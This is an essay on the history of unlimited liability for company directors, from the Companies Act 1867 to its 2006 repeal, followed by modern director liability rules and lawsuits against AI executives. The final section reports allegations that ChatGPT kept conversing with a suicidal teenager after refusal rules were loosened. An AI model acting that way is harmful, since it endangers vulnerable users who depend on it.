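The witnesses disagreed about whether investors should have to look after themselves. William Newmarch, a banker, thought that anyone foolish enough to invest in a business he knew nothing about must take the consequences. George Browne, a barrister and company director, answered that Parliament had made limited liability generally available in order to attract small savers, who were less able to look after themselves or to understand long legal documents. Browne's point was awkward for Lowe, because reformers in the 1850s had argued for limited liability on behalf of people with small savings.

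Lowe and his allies had a more practical worry that official safeguards would make people careless. When witnesses suggested that the registrar should examine companies' documents before registering them, Lowe said it would "put to sleep all private vigilance". He thought investors would trust the registrar and then blame him. Forster likewise thought that requiring companies to collect at least 20% of the price of their shares would lead creditors to stop examining the people they lent to. This objection is reasonable when an official certificate might pass for a guarantee, but it is weaker against Webster's and Romilly's proposals, which involved no official approval. A lender to a company with unlimited-liability directors would have had more reason to investigate them, because their fortunes would have been part of his security.

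### Why the committee made it optional

Trade was still depressed while the committee sat, and the businessmen who gave evidence were more worried about shareholders' liability than about directors'. Before 1866 companies had often announced a much larger capital than they needed, to look impressive, and left most of it uncalled. Newmarch described a company that needed £1 million, formed itself with a capital of £2 million and then found its shares unsaleable. Watkin gave the example of a £50 share on which the holder had paid £5. The business might never need more than another £20, but the holder was still liable for £45 and had to keep money idle in case the company called for it.

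The remedy was to let companies reduce their capital or divide it into smaller shares. The previous government had tried to permit smaller shares in 1866, but the Lords rejected its bill by 17 votes to 14. Newmarch, Drake and the financial agent David Chadwick all joined deputations asking the Board of Trade for the power to reduce capital. All three also gave evidence to the committee, which recommended granting it.

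Parliament made only two concessions to those who wanted stricter control of directors. It required every new company to hold a general meeting within four months of registration, and it allowed companies to adopt the commandite model, in which managers had unlimited liability. Making the model optional fitted the committee's general view that people should make whatever contracts they liked. If unlimited liability for managers really reassured investors and lenders, companies would adopt it, and if not, there was no reason to force it on them. George Bramwell had used the same reasoning about limited liability in 1854. Keeping the model optional also met Northcote's condition, since a compulsory rule would have taken limited liability away from every director.

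Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, had admitted during the panic that limited companies brought a new danger, because a fall in a company's share price could start a run on it. But he was delighted with the outcome, and wrote on 31 August 1867 that the committee "was asked to confine limited liability; it has extended and completed it". He said it had not given way at all to the many plausible proposals pressed on it, although limited liability was then extremely unpopular. His description is fair, because shareholders could now hope for a smaller liability and no director would have a larger one unless his company chose it.

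### The Companies Act 1867

The government drafted a bill from the committee's resolutions, and Parliament hurried it through at the end of the session. According to Hansard, its second reading in the Commons, on 5 August, took a few minutes before the House adjourned at half past two in the morning. Members discussed only the protection of creditors when a company reduced its capital. Ten days later Lord Redesdale complained in the Lords that he had been unable to get a copy until that afternoon. The Duke of Richmond, who introduced the bill there, described its provisions on capital, shares and charities. Hansard records no mention of the provision on directors in either debate. The Act's passage therefore doesn't show that many members had thought about unlimited liability for directors, let alone that they expected much from it.

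The Act came into force on 1 September 1867. Sections 4 to 8 dealt with directors, and Hong Kong copied the main provisions in its *Ordinance No. 1 of 1877*.

A limited company could have directors with unlimited liability in two ways. Under section 4, the founders of a new company could include a clause in its memorandum giving unlimited liability to its directors, its managers, or the managing director alone. Under section 8, an existing company could add such a clause by special resolution, which needed three-quarters of the votes at one meeting and confirmation at a second. The company's regulations had to allow the change, so the members might first have to amend them by another special resolution. Section 8 did not require the consent of the directors already in office.

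A company could make the managing director alone personally liable. This was useful because it put the risk on the person who ran the company from day to day, and spared a part-time director whom the rest of the board regularly outvoted.

Section 7 introduced the rule that a candidate must receive written notice of the liability, and the 1908 Act kept it. Without this notice, a man might have joined the board of a company with "Limited" in its name and learned only when it failed that he could lose his house.

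Section 5 set how much each director owed. Suppose that winding up begins on 1 June 1870, and that after selling the company's property and calling up the shares the liquidator is still £20,000 short. The company took on £12,000 of this debt before 1 March and £8,000 after. A director still in office can owe the whole £20,000. One who left on 1 March can owe up to £12,000, because he is not liable for debts incurred after he left. One who left in April 1869 owes nothing beyond what is unpaid on his shares, because he left more than a year before winding up began.

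The one-year limit was reasonable for a director who had retired honestly, and without one few people would have dared to join a board. But a director who had approved ruinous loans and saw trouble coming could resign and, if the company survived another year, leave his successors to pay for them.

The directors normally owed nothing extra unless the court found it necessary for paying the debts and costs. Section 6 let the court set off money that the company owed a director against money that he owed it, a concession also available to members of unlimited companies.

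So the shareholders' unpaid capital would normally have been used before the directors' private fortunes. In the case that had prompted the inquiry, Overend, Gurney's shareholders paid £25 of the £35 outstanding on each share, leaving £10 a share that the liquidators could still call. If the 1867 rules had applied to the company, the court would probably have had no reason to ask the directors for anything extra. The rules protected creditors, but the "farmers, tradesmen, domestic servants, peers, and peasants" whose losses another MP, Walter Morrison, had described to the Commons were mainly shareholders. The Act did little for them unless the threat of liability made directors more careful.

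The scheme also differed from the commandite it was supposed to permit, because shareholders could still vote out a director with unlimited liability. This addressed Salomons's fear that one or two men would control all the capital, but it made the post less attractive to anyone with a fortune to lose.

### A rule for directors to choose

The promoters wrote a new company's memorandum and often chose themselves or their friends as its first directors, so they were in effect deciding whether to risk their own property. The Spectator's *The Decline of Joint-Stock Enterprise*, published in December 1869, argued that shareholders elected the board only in theory. Promoters picked the first directors, the directors picked their successors, and the shareholders' meetings, held twice a year and usually packed, could not exercise "the smallest effective control". If that was roughly true, few shareholders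 would have forced unlimited liability on a board that did not want it. Directors and their allies could block the special resolution needed to impose it with just over a quarter of the votes.

An optional rule can still do some good if people outside the company respond to it. Suppose a company borrows £100,000 at 5%, but lenders would accept 4% if its five directors had unlimited liability. The company would save £1,000 a year and could offer each director £200 for taking the risk. A director who knew that the business was sound might accept. One who had property and expected the business to collapse within two years would refuse, and lenders could take his refusal as a warning. Once enough companies had adopted the clause, lenders might begin to distrust those that had not.

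But a director with no property could take the £200 and lose nothing when the company failed. Lenders would have to find out what each director owned before accepting a lower rate of interest in return for his promise, and a fortune that looked safe could be gone within months. The Gurney family had paid John Gurney, a partner in Overend, Gurney, £2,000 a year and told him not to dismiss his servants, so that nobody would guess how badly the firm was doing.

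Watkin wanted to stop dishonest promoters from floating unsound companies, but an optional clause could not do that because they were free to leave it out. It also gave no bargaining power to people who had no dealings with the company, such as a passer-by scalded by its boiler. If such a person won damages against a company that had adopted the clause, the directors' money would help to pay them, but only because someone else had wanted the clause.

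The Spectator reported that investors distrusted directors so much that they preferred railway loans paying 4% to railway shares paying 5%. This distrust should have been an opportunity for directors willing to risk their own property. The article proposed better-paid managers, a monthly meeting of the larger shareholders and an independent inspector. It also proposed a compulsory state audit for banks and insurers, because their failure would ruin other people as well as their shareholders. It did not mention the option that Parliament had created two years earlier.

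## Why did unlimited liability for directors fall out of use, and what was repealed in 2006?

The option of unlimited liability for directors, which Parliament created in 1867, stayed in British company law for 142 years, but there is little sign that companies used it. Directors had an obvious reason to avoid it, and lenders found better ways to protect themselves. More and more limited companies were also owned by the people who ran them, so there was no separate group of managers to make liable.

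### How many companies used it

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that gave their directors unlimited liability. The nearest thing to evidence is a footnote in *Judging Salomon* by the economic historian Ville (1999). He writes that the commandite "remained uncommon in Britain", and that businessmen preferred ordinary incorporation because the 1867 scheme did not limit directors' liability. He gives no figures, and he describes the scheme as one for partnerships, although the Act offered it to limited companies.

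A historian could count the companies that adopted the clause, because each had to put it in its memorandum and file the memorandum with the registrar. The National Archives hold almost 46,000 boxes, files and volumes on companies dissolved between 1855 and 1976. Harris (2009), in *The Private Origins of the Private Company*, used these records to draw a random sample of 50 companies registered in 1892. He studied their capital, shareholders and articles, but does not report whether any of them had directors with unlimited liability. Even if he had, the sample would be too small to show how common the clause was. If one company in 50 had adopted it, a random sample of 50 would include no such company about a third of the time.

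So "rarely used" is a reasonable guess, and the explanations that follow are explanations of a guess.

### Why directors and lenders passed it over

A careful director with a large fortune had the most to lose from unlimited liability, so he was the most likely to refuse the post. There is little British evidence of such refusals, perhaps because so few companies asked. The problem is clearer in Germany, where the law had long allowed limited partnerships whose managers were fully liable. When Germany began to acquire colonies in 1884, investors found this form almost useless there. A partner willing to live in a colony was unlikely to be rich enough to reassure them, and a rich partner in Germany did not want to risk his fortune on events thousands of miles away.

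German businessmen also complained that anyone who wanted to help manage a partnership in Germany had to accept unlimited liability. In 1892 Germany introduced the GmbH, a company for small firms in which neither owners nor managers were liable for the firm's debts. By 1912 about 30% of new German enterprises took this form. Many Germans who were used to the commandite had wanted an alternative to it, as had the English, whose habits it did not suit according to Robert Lowe's 1856 speech to the Commons.

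A reluctant director might still have accepted the risk for higher pay if lenders or investors had valued his promise enough to pay for it, but apparently they did not. In the middle of the century, creditors could rely on the unpaid part of the share price, which shareholders owed from their private property. Harris describes how companies then cut the face value of their shares from tens or even hundreds of pounds to as little as £1, and began to collect the whole price at once. By the 1870s, on his account, shareholders no longer had to fear large calls, so creditors had lost that reserve. This was the time for creditors to ask for the backing of the directors' private fortunes, if they had badly wanted a replacement.

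Lenders took security over the company's own property instead. A company would issue a debenture, a document acknowledging a loan, and back it with a floating charge. This gave the lender a claim on a changing stock of goods, such as the boots in a warehouse, which the company could keep selling until it defaulted. If the company failed, the lender was paid from the proceeds of those goods before ordinary suppliers. Lenders with this protection had less need to know what each director owned.

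### Owners who ran their own companies

The reformers of the 1850s had in mind companies with many shareholders and a few managers, but the companies people formed were increasingly different. Harris found that an average of 445 companies a year registered from 1856 to 1869, and 3,661 a year in the 1890s. As registrations rose, the average nominal capital of a new company fell from £170,188 in 1863–69 to £54,479 in the 1890s and £33,519 in 1900–07. Companies with a nominal capital below £5,000 made up about 21% of those registered in 1877 and 40% in 1906.

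Nominal capital is an imperfect measure because companies in the 1860s often announced far more than they meant to collect. Part of the fall must come from companies giving up this habit, but that cannot explain why the number of companies rose so fast. In the 1892 sample, two-thirds of the companies that reported their paid-up capital had collected less than £10,000.

Most of the small companies were family firms, partnerships or one-man businesses that had changed their legal form. The barrister Francis Palmer published a guide for their owners, which had reached its tenth edition by 1892. In it he wrote that the 1862 Act had freed the community from "the tyranny of unlimited liability", and that thousands of businesses had noticed.

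Harris describes one of these conversions. In 1892 four men combined two small Derbyshire coal mines, which together employed 58 people, into the Ollersett Collieries Company Limited. They took 1,201 shares of £10 between them in exchange for the mines, and the company treated £9 of each share as already paid. Three other people took one share each to make up the seven members the law required. The four owners became the directors, with no limit on their term of office, and voted on the board according to their shareholdings. If they disagreed about how to work the mines, two outsiders, a bleacher and a paper maker, would decide.

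As partners, the four had been liable for all the debts of their mines. As shareholders, they owed £1 on each share, or £1,201 in all, even if the company failed owing £10,000. Their articles of association also expressly exempted directors from liability for the company's debts. Adopting the 1867 clause would have restored the liability they had just paid a lawyer to remove, and only three members, with one share each, would have had limited liability.

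The commandite depends on a division between managers and investors, but at Ollersett they were the same people. Requiring managers to bear unlimited liability there would have meant requiring owners to bear it, a rule Parliament had abandoned in 1855.

This explanation does not account for the large companies, which still had outside shareholders and boards that owned only part of the business. Unlimited liability must have fallen out of use there because directors were reluctant to accept it and lenders were indifferent to it. The division would also still matter in an AI developer whose executives owned only a small part of it.

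### *Salomon v Salomon* and the private company

Until the House of Lords ruled in November 1896, it was uncertain whether one owner could trade with limited liability by giving six relatives a share each. Aron Salomon, who had built a boot business in east London over 30 years, did so in July 1892. He, his wife, a daughter and four sons each took one £1 share in a new company. Salomon then sold the company his business for 20,000 fully paid shares and a £10,000 debenture, which made him a secured creditor of a company he controlled.

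Strikes and a change in government contracts soon ruined the company. Salomon claimed the remaining assets under his debenture, ahead of suppliers who had given credit without security. The liquidator asked the court to make Salomon pay the suppliers himself.

Mr Justice Vaughan Williams agreed with the liquidator. He held that the company was only Salomon's agent, so Salomon had to cover the debts it had run up on his behalf. The Court of Appeal reached the same result for a different reason. Lord Justice Lindley said that Parliament had never meant to give limited liability to sole traders, and that six of the members were there only so that the seventh could have it. The House of Lords reversed the decision. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, said that "One share is enough" and that the Act required seven members but set no conditions on their motives or the size of their interest.

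If the lower courts had prevailed, people like Salomon would have had to pay their companies' debts without limit. Supporters of the commandite wanted similar liability for managers, but this liability would have depended on ownership, so a hired managing director with one share would have owed nothing.

Harris thinks Salomon was less concerned with escaping his creditors than with his sons. Four of them worked for him, the eldest practically ran the business, and they kept asking for a share in it. Hundreds of other families had turned their firms into companies for similar reasons. The sons' demands may well explain the shares, but they explain the debenture less well, because its priority over other creditors mattered only if the company failed.

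Some politicians remained uneasy about one-man companies. Hansard records that on 7 May 1906 an MP named Maclean asked the government to "stop or mitigate this abuse". David Lloyd George, the President of the Board of Trade, replied that he was waiting for a committee's report. The Companies Act 1907 then made such companies easier to form. It defined a "private company" as one that had no more than 50 members, restricted transfers of its shares, and did not offer them to the public. A private company needed only two members and did not have to file the balance sheet that the Act now required of public companies. By Harris's count, more than 41,000 private companies registered in the following decade, compared with fewer than 9,000 public ones.

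In the same year Parliament finally gave Britain a true commandite, in the *Limited Partnerships Act 1907*. An investor who took back any of his contribution became liable for the firm's debts up to that amount. A manager who chose a limited partnership over a private company had to disclose slightly less but gave up his own limited liability, which few people running a small business would have thought worthwhile.

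### Did owners become directors to protect themselves?

An owner's shareholding limited what he could lose through the company's debts, whether or not he was a director. Owners therefore didn't need to join the board for protection, though this is sometimes given as the reason that owners and directors overlapped. Thomas Bennett, the largest shareholder at Ollersett, held 467 shares and so could have had to pay another £467. He would have owed the same if he had stayed off the board and let the other three run the mines.

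Bennett sat on the board because he was already running a mine and wanted to keep running it. But the company's rules required directors to be owners, and a director who held fewer than 100 shares lost his seat. This minimum, which lawyers call a share qualification, was meant to ensure that directors had some of their own money in the business.

Joining the board could increase an owner's personal risk. Limited liability does not excuse a person's own wrong, and the UK Supreme Court rejected two directors' argument to the contrary in *Lifestyle Equities*. If Bennett had ordered a blast knowing that it would bring down a neighbour's cottage, the neighbour could have claimed the whole cost of the cottage from him, and the £467 would have been irrelevant. An owner who had never visited the mine would not have faced such a claim. Ollersett's articles promised to indemnify the directors for any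 liability, but they could recover only what the company was able to pay.

Incorporation therefore freed owner-managers from the debts they were most likely to face, those owed to banks and suppliers, but they remained liable for harm they personally caused.

### What a bank can demand and a stranger cannot

A bank can protect itself against limited liability by refusing to lend to a small company until its owner personally guarantees the loan. Harris lists guarantees among the ways a company's founders could reassure lenders without giving up limited liability. He adds that founders could offer well-informed creditors extra security, leaving less of the company's property for everyone else.

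Suppose a company fails with £4,000 of assets. It owes £5,000 to a bank, £3,000 to a supplier and £2,000 in damages to a passer-by whom its cart injured. One wealthy person owns and directs it. If we ignore the cost of winding up the company, what each creditor recovers depends on what the owner has agreed to.

| What the owner has agreed to | Bank gets | Supplier gets | Passer-by gets | Owner pays |
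|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2,000 | £1,200 | £800 | Nothing |
| A guarantee to the bank | £5,000 | £1,200 | £800 | £3,000 |
| A guarantee, and a charge over the company's assets | £5,000 | Nothing | Nothing | £1,000 |
| Unlimited liability as a director | £5,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 | £6,000 |

The guarantee gets the bank everything it is owed and costs the owner half as much as unlimited liability would. Once he has signed it, he also has a reason to let the bank take a charge over the company's assets, because every pound the bank recovers from the company reduces what he must pay. In the example, the charge saves him £2,000, which the supplier and the passer-by lose.

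The bank has its own reason to prefer a guarantee when the owner is not rich. If he has only £3,000, a guarantee still gets the bank its £5,000, with £2,000 from the company and £3,000 from him. Under the 1867 clause, his £3,000 would go into a pool for all the creditors, who would receive 70p in the pound, so the bank would get £3,500.

This is probably the best explanation of why lenders to small companies did not insist on the clause. Creditors with the power to bargain could get something better. The clause would mainly have helped small suppliers, who seldom negotiated over a company's memorandum, and injured strangers, who had no chance to. Since its use depended on somebody asking for it, its rarity is poor evidence that these groups did not need it.

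### The repeal

Parliament kept the option through several rewritings of company law. *Secretarial practice*, a manual for company secretaries, prints it as section 146 of the Companies Act 1929, in words close to those of the 1908 Act. It last appeared in the *Companies Act 1985*, where section 306 repeated the option and the written warning to incoming directors, and section 307 let an existing company add the clause later. Its survival does not show that companies were using it, because consolidating Acts usually carry old provisions forward whether or not anyone needs them.

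In March 2005 the government published plans for a thorough reform in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Company Law Reform* (2005). One of its aims was to write the law with small companies in mind, and its draft guidance said that the shareholders and directors of a typical private company might well be the same people. Unlimited liability for directors appeared near the end, in an annex of miscellaneous repeals, which began by saying that 150 years of development had left many provisions that were "no longer required".

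The other items on the list suggest that the government considered unlimited liability for directors obsolete. They included the power to convert shares into stock, rules on untaxed payments to directors, and a duty on insurers to publish six-monthly statements, which a regulator's supervision had replaced. The government also proposed to abolish the power to reserve part of a company's uncalled capital for use only in a winding up. Like directors' unlimited liability, this reserve had given creditors private money to fall back on, but it meant little once companies collected the full price of their shares at the start.

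The annex called the statutory rules on directors' share qualifications "obsolete". These rules governed how a director acquired the shares that the articles required him to hold. After their repeal, a company could still require its directors to own shares, because shareholders can put any lawful rule in the articles. The annex said only that the government planned "similarly" to repeal unlimited liability for directors. It gave no separate reason, did not state how many companies had the clause, and did not address whether personal liability made directors more careful.

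Parliament enacted the repeal in the Companies Act 2006, and it took effect on 1 October 2009, according to the official note to the *Companies Act 1985*. The section of the Insolvency Act that set out what directors with unlimited liability owed was repealed at the same time. A saving provision kept the old rules in force for liabilities that had arisen before that date, and for anyone who had been in office since before then on the understanding that their liability would be unlimited.

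A director who accepted such a post in 2005, after receiving the written warning, and still held it when the company failed in 2012 could owe the whole shortfall, including debts from 2011, because she was appointed before the repeal. A colleague who joined the board in November 2009 would owe nothing under these rules, even if the memorandum still contained the clause. Without the saving provision, creditors who had lent money relying on the first director's wealth would have lost their claim to it as soon as the repeal took effect.

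The repeal left directors' liability for fault in place. A director who commits a tort still owes damages to the victim, and the 2006 Act wrote directors' duties into statute. Liability for wrongful trading also continued. According to the Insolvency Service's *Part 8 Directors, their duties and powers*, it concerns directors who knew, or ought to have known, that their company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. Directors can still sign personal guarantees. The repeal removed a ready-made way for a limited company to promise all its creditors, including strangers, that its directors would pay if it could not.

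The government repealed the clause because it believed nobody needed it, so the repeal was not a decision by Parliament that personal liability for directors had failed. The clause's long disuse before 2006 is better evidence against personal liability, but only against schemes that let companies choose whether to adopt it.

### Where managers still have unlimited liability

The commandite survives among some very large companies in Germany and France. The German *Kommanditgesellschaft auf Aktien* and the French *société en commandite par actions* are partnerships limited by shares. They can sell shares to the public, and their shareholders have limited liability, but they must have at least one general partner who is liable for all the firm's debts. Merck and Henkel use the German form, and Michelin and Hermès use the French one. François Michelin ran the family's tyre company for more than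 40 years as a partner with unlimited liability.

These firms show that a large modern business can raise money from the public on such terms. They are weaker evidence that wealthy people will risk personal ruin to manage one. The form appeals to founding families because outside shareholders cannot simply vote out the general partner, which is the advantage Mill saw in it for inventors. But the general partner can itself be a company. At Henkel it is Henkel Management AG, and at Hermès it is a family company named after Émile Hermès. British investment funds organised as limited partnerships also commonly use a limited company. The general partner's liability is still unlimited in law, but creditors can collect only what that company owns, not the personal property of the people who run it.

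## When do directors and executives pay personally under today's law?

Now that the Victorian option is gone, British directors are personally liable only for something they did or failed to do, and American law is similar. Even managers who lose in court often pay nothing, because the company or an insurer pays for them.

### Britain

A person injured by a company can sue a director who took part in the wrong, but under *Lifestyle Equities* a director who merely procured it must have known the essential facts. Directors' liability for careless advice is narrower. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), two people bought a health-food franchise in reliance on the company's over-optimistic forecasts, and sued its managing director when the business failed. The House of Lords rejected the claim because he had never led them to think he was personally responsible for the forecasts.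 By the same reasoning, a chief executive who announces that a model is safe is probably not liable to everyone who believes her. If she knows it is unsafe, she may be liable for fraud, even though she was speaking for the company.

When a director breaks the duty of care owed to the company, the board decides whether to sue, and boards rarely sue their own members. A shareholder needs a court's permission to bring the claim on the company's behalf. A director is more likely to be sued if the company fails, because a liquidator then decides in the board's place.

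The liquidator can also sue a director for wrongful trading. She is not liable if she took every step she should have taken to limit creditors' losses once she should have seen that insolvency was unavoidable. Suppose she did not, and the company's debts exceeded its assets by £4 million at that point and by £7 million when it stopped trading. Courts usually start from the £3 million increase when deciding how much she must pay. In June 2024 the High Court ordered two former directors of BHS, a department store chain that collapsed in 2016, to pay at least £18 million for wrongful trading and breaches of duty.

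Wrongful trading is the closest thing in British law today to the Victorian option, since the money directors pay goes to the creditors as a group. But it has little to do with safety, because a developer with billions in the bank can release a dangerous model without trading wrongfully.

A court can also ban a director of an insolvent company from managing companies for two to 15 years if his conduct shows he is unfit to manage one. Since 2015 it has been able to order a banned director to compensate creditors for losses he caused.

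Criminal law covers more of how a solvent company is run. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, if a company commits a safety offence with a director's or manager's "consent or connivance", or because of their "neglect", that person is guilty too. Consenting means knowing what is happening and agreeing to it, and conniving means knowing and letting it continue. Neglect is wider and covers a manager who did not know about a danger but should have asked. In *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords upheld a managing director's conviction after a dumper truck overturned and killed its driver. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

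Several other statutes have similar clauses, including the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Online Safety Act 2023. Some, such as the Bribery Act 2010, do not cover neglect. All of them apply only if the company has committed an offence, so they would cover a manager who approved an unsafe model only if a statute made the company's own conduct a crime.

### The United States

American courts also hold managers liable for torts they personally took part in. In California, where OpenAI and several other frontier developers are based, the leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman had installed outdoor lights at her flat after a burglary, and the board of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder attacked her the night she did so. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally.

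The test has two parts. The director must have authorised, directed or taken part in the harmful conduct, or have known or had reason to know of a hazard under his control and carelessly failed to deal with it. The victim must also show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. Under this test, a chief executive who read the safety team's warning and released the model anyway is much easier to hold liable than a board member who never saw it.

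Shareholders have a separate claim under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations over payments to doctors. Its shareholders said that the directors should have stopped the payments. The judge, William Allen, said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention, but he called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders must therefore prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

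For years, few shareholders got such a case past the first stage. That changed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, although ice cream was the company's only product. The court let the case go ahead. Boeing's shareholders won a similar ruling in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2023, a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that executives also owe the duty, each for their own part of the business.

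Model safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that never discussed dangerous capabilities, or that deliberately ignored repeated warnings from its safety staff, would risk liability. A board that held monthly reviews, read the test results and still made a foolish decision would probably not be liable. The rule therefore does more to keep boards informed than to make them choose well. Any damages go to the company, so the families of people harmed by a model get nothing from them.

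The strictest American rule is criminal. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a small Buffalo firm that bought drugs, relabelled them and resold them. The firm shipped two mislabelled or adulterated products across state lines. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had proved that he knew the products were mislabelled or adulterated. The food and drug law made the shipments a crime whether or not anyone intended harm, and Dotterweich had a responsible share in the business that shipped the products.

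The Court explained the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him by letter and found signs of them again months later. Park said he had left sanitation to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. A manager in his position has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Two executives of an egg company were sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not show that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

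The *Park* rule comes closer than any tort to the Victorian idea that whoever runs a business should answer for it. It also spares a subordinate who had no power over the matter, while the 1867 option did not spare an outvoted director. But it applies only under statutes that make the underlying conduct a crime without proof of intent, mostly those on food, drugs and pollution. Congress has not made AI models subject to such a law, although new bills would widen executives' liability in other ways.

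### Who pays a $10 million judgment?

Delaware lets a company put a clause in its charter excusing directors from paying damages for carelessness. The legislature allowed this in 1986, after a court held Trans Union's directors liable for selling the company too hastily. Since 2022 the clause has been able to cover senior officers too, but only against shareholders' own claims, not claims that belong to the company. It cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing breaches of the law. It also does not affect outsiders' claims, because outsiders never agreed to the charter. In Britain, section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 makes such clauses void.

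Indemnification matters more when outsiders sue. A Delaware company may pay its managers' legal costs, settlements and damages if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. It may also repay a criminal fine if the manager had, in addition, no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. British companies may cover their directors' liability to outsiders but not their criminal fines or regulators' penalties.

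Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance. One part of the policy reimburses the company for indemnifying its managers, usually after a deductible. Another part pays the managers directly when the company cannot indemnify them, for instance because it is bankrupt.

Suppose a model helps thieves steal $10 million from a pension fund. The fund sues the developer's chief executive, and a jury finds that she should not have approved the release. The developer is a Delaware company that has promised to indemnify her wherever the law allows. The company has a $20 million insurance policy and bears the first $1 million of any loss that it indemnifies. The table below shows who pays, leaving out legal costs except where noted.

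| Circumstances | Company pays | Insurer pays | Chief executive pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was careless but honest, and the company is solvent | $1 million | $9 million | Nothing |
| She was careless but honest, and the company is bankrupt | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |
| The same, but legal costs and other claims have used up $14 million of the policy | Nothing | $6 million | $4 million |
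| She was careless but honest, the company is solvent, and the policy excludes AI | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same exclusion, but the company is bankrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |
| A court finds that she deliberately hid test results | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |

In this example, an honest executive of a solvent company pays nothing, whether or not the company has insurance. She pays if the company has failed and the policy is exhausted or does not apply, or if a court finds that she was dishonest. In the last row, the fund would normally sue the company as well and collect from it, and the company could then choose to recover the money from her.

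But if a director owes the money to the company, as in a *Caremark* case, Delaware does not let the company indemnify her for the judgment, because it would be paying itself. The company can still buy insurance that covers the judgment, which is why Boeing's directors could settle their shareholders' claim for $237.5 million with the insurers paying.

Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and profits the manager had no right to, but most apply the exclusion only after a court has made a final finding of such conduct. A manager accused of lying can therefore settle before trial, admit nothing and let the insurer pay. The victims may also prefer to settle, since proving the lie could cost them the insurance money and leave them with only what the manager owns.

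The law also limits insurance, and the limits differ by state. Nobody can insure against a prison sentence, and California forbids insurance for wilful wrongs and for punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021) that public policy did not forbid insurance for a director's fraud.

Directors do sometimes pay personally. In 2005, ten former outside directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, agreed to pay $13 million of their own money toward a $168 million settlement. The claimants had insisted on personal payments. Enron was bankrupt, and its losses far exceeded its directors' insurance.

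### Lawsuits against AI executives

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to invented characters on the company's Character.AI service. Her lawyers call *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company, in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which deals with later cases against OpenAI.

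Garcia alleged that the founders had helped to design the chatbot and put it on the market knowing that it could harm children, after leaving Google because it was too cautious to release something similar. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, without deciding whether either founder was to blame. In January 2026 the company, the founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders paid anything themselves.

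The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Adam was 16 when he killed himself that April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, accuses Altman of speeding up the launch of the model GPT-4o in May 2024, overruling the safety team and cutting months of testing although he knew the risks to vulnerable users. The Raines say this makes him liable for negligence and strictly liable for a defective product. They also want punitive damages. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

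The negligence claim fits the California test reasonably well, because the complaint alleges that Altman made certain decisions himself. Strict liability is harder to apply to him, because it normally falls on the business that makes or sells a product. The Raines must persuade the court both that ChatGPT is a product and that Altman, as chief executive, counts as its maker or seller.

They also have to connect Altman's decisions to Adam's death. Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's written instructions for its models. It says that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss suicide with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of forbidden content. The complaint says that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that OpenAI's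 own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

A court could accept all this and find OpenAI liable without finding Altman liable. The complaint alleges generally that he directed the company's safety policies, but its specific accusations against him concern the launch date and the testing. He could answer that more testing in May 2024 would not have prevented a change of instructions in February 2025. The Raines could reply that proper testing would have revealed the danger, and that he would then have known not to relax the rules. Whether he is liable will depend on internal messages and on who approved what.

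The complaint leaves room to add up to ten employees who took part in the same decisions and up to ten investors who pressed for an early release. Investing money would not by itself make the investors liable. The claim against them depends on whether they helped run the business, which makes it similar to the commandite's rule that backers must stay out of management.

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to join the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. Altman and the company supported the petition, and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California halted arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound until a judge took charge of the combined cases. A court would normally decide whether Altman could be a defendant when it heard those arguments. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the state's Judicial Council then sent the cases to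 San Francisco. They were still there on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

More suits have followed. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought for a 34-year-old Californian who says ChatGPT nearly caused his death, also names Altman. It cites the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman, which the complaint attributes to safety concerns, and his return five days later. The dismissal might help show that Altman had heard such concerns, but Lines would still have to show that they were about the danger that hurt him.

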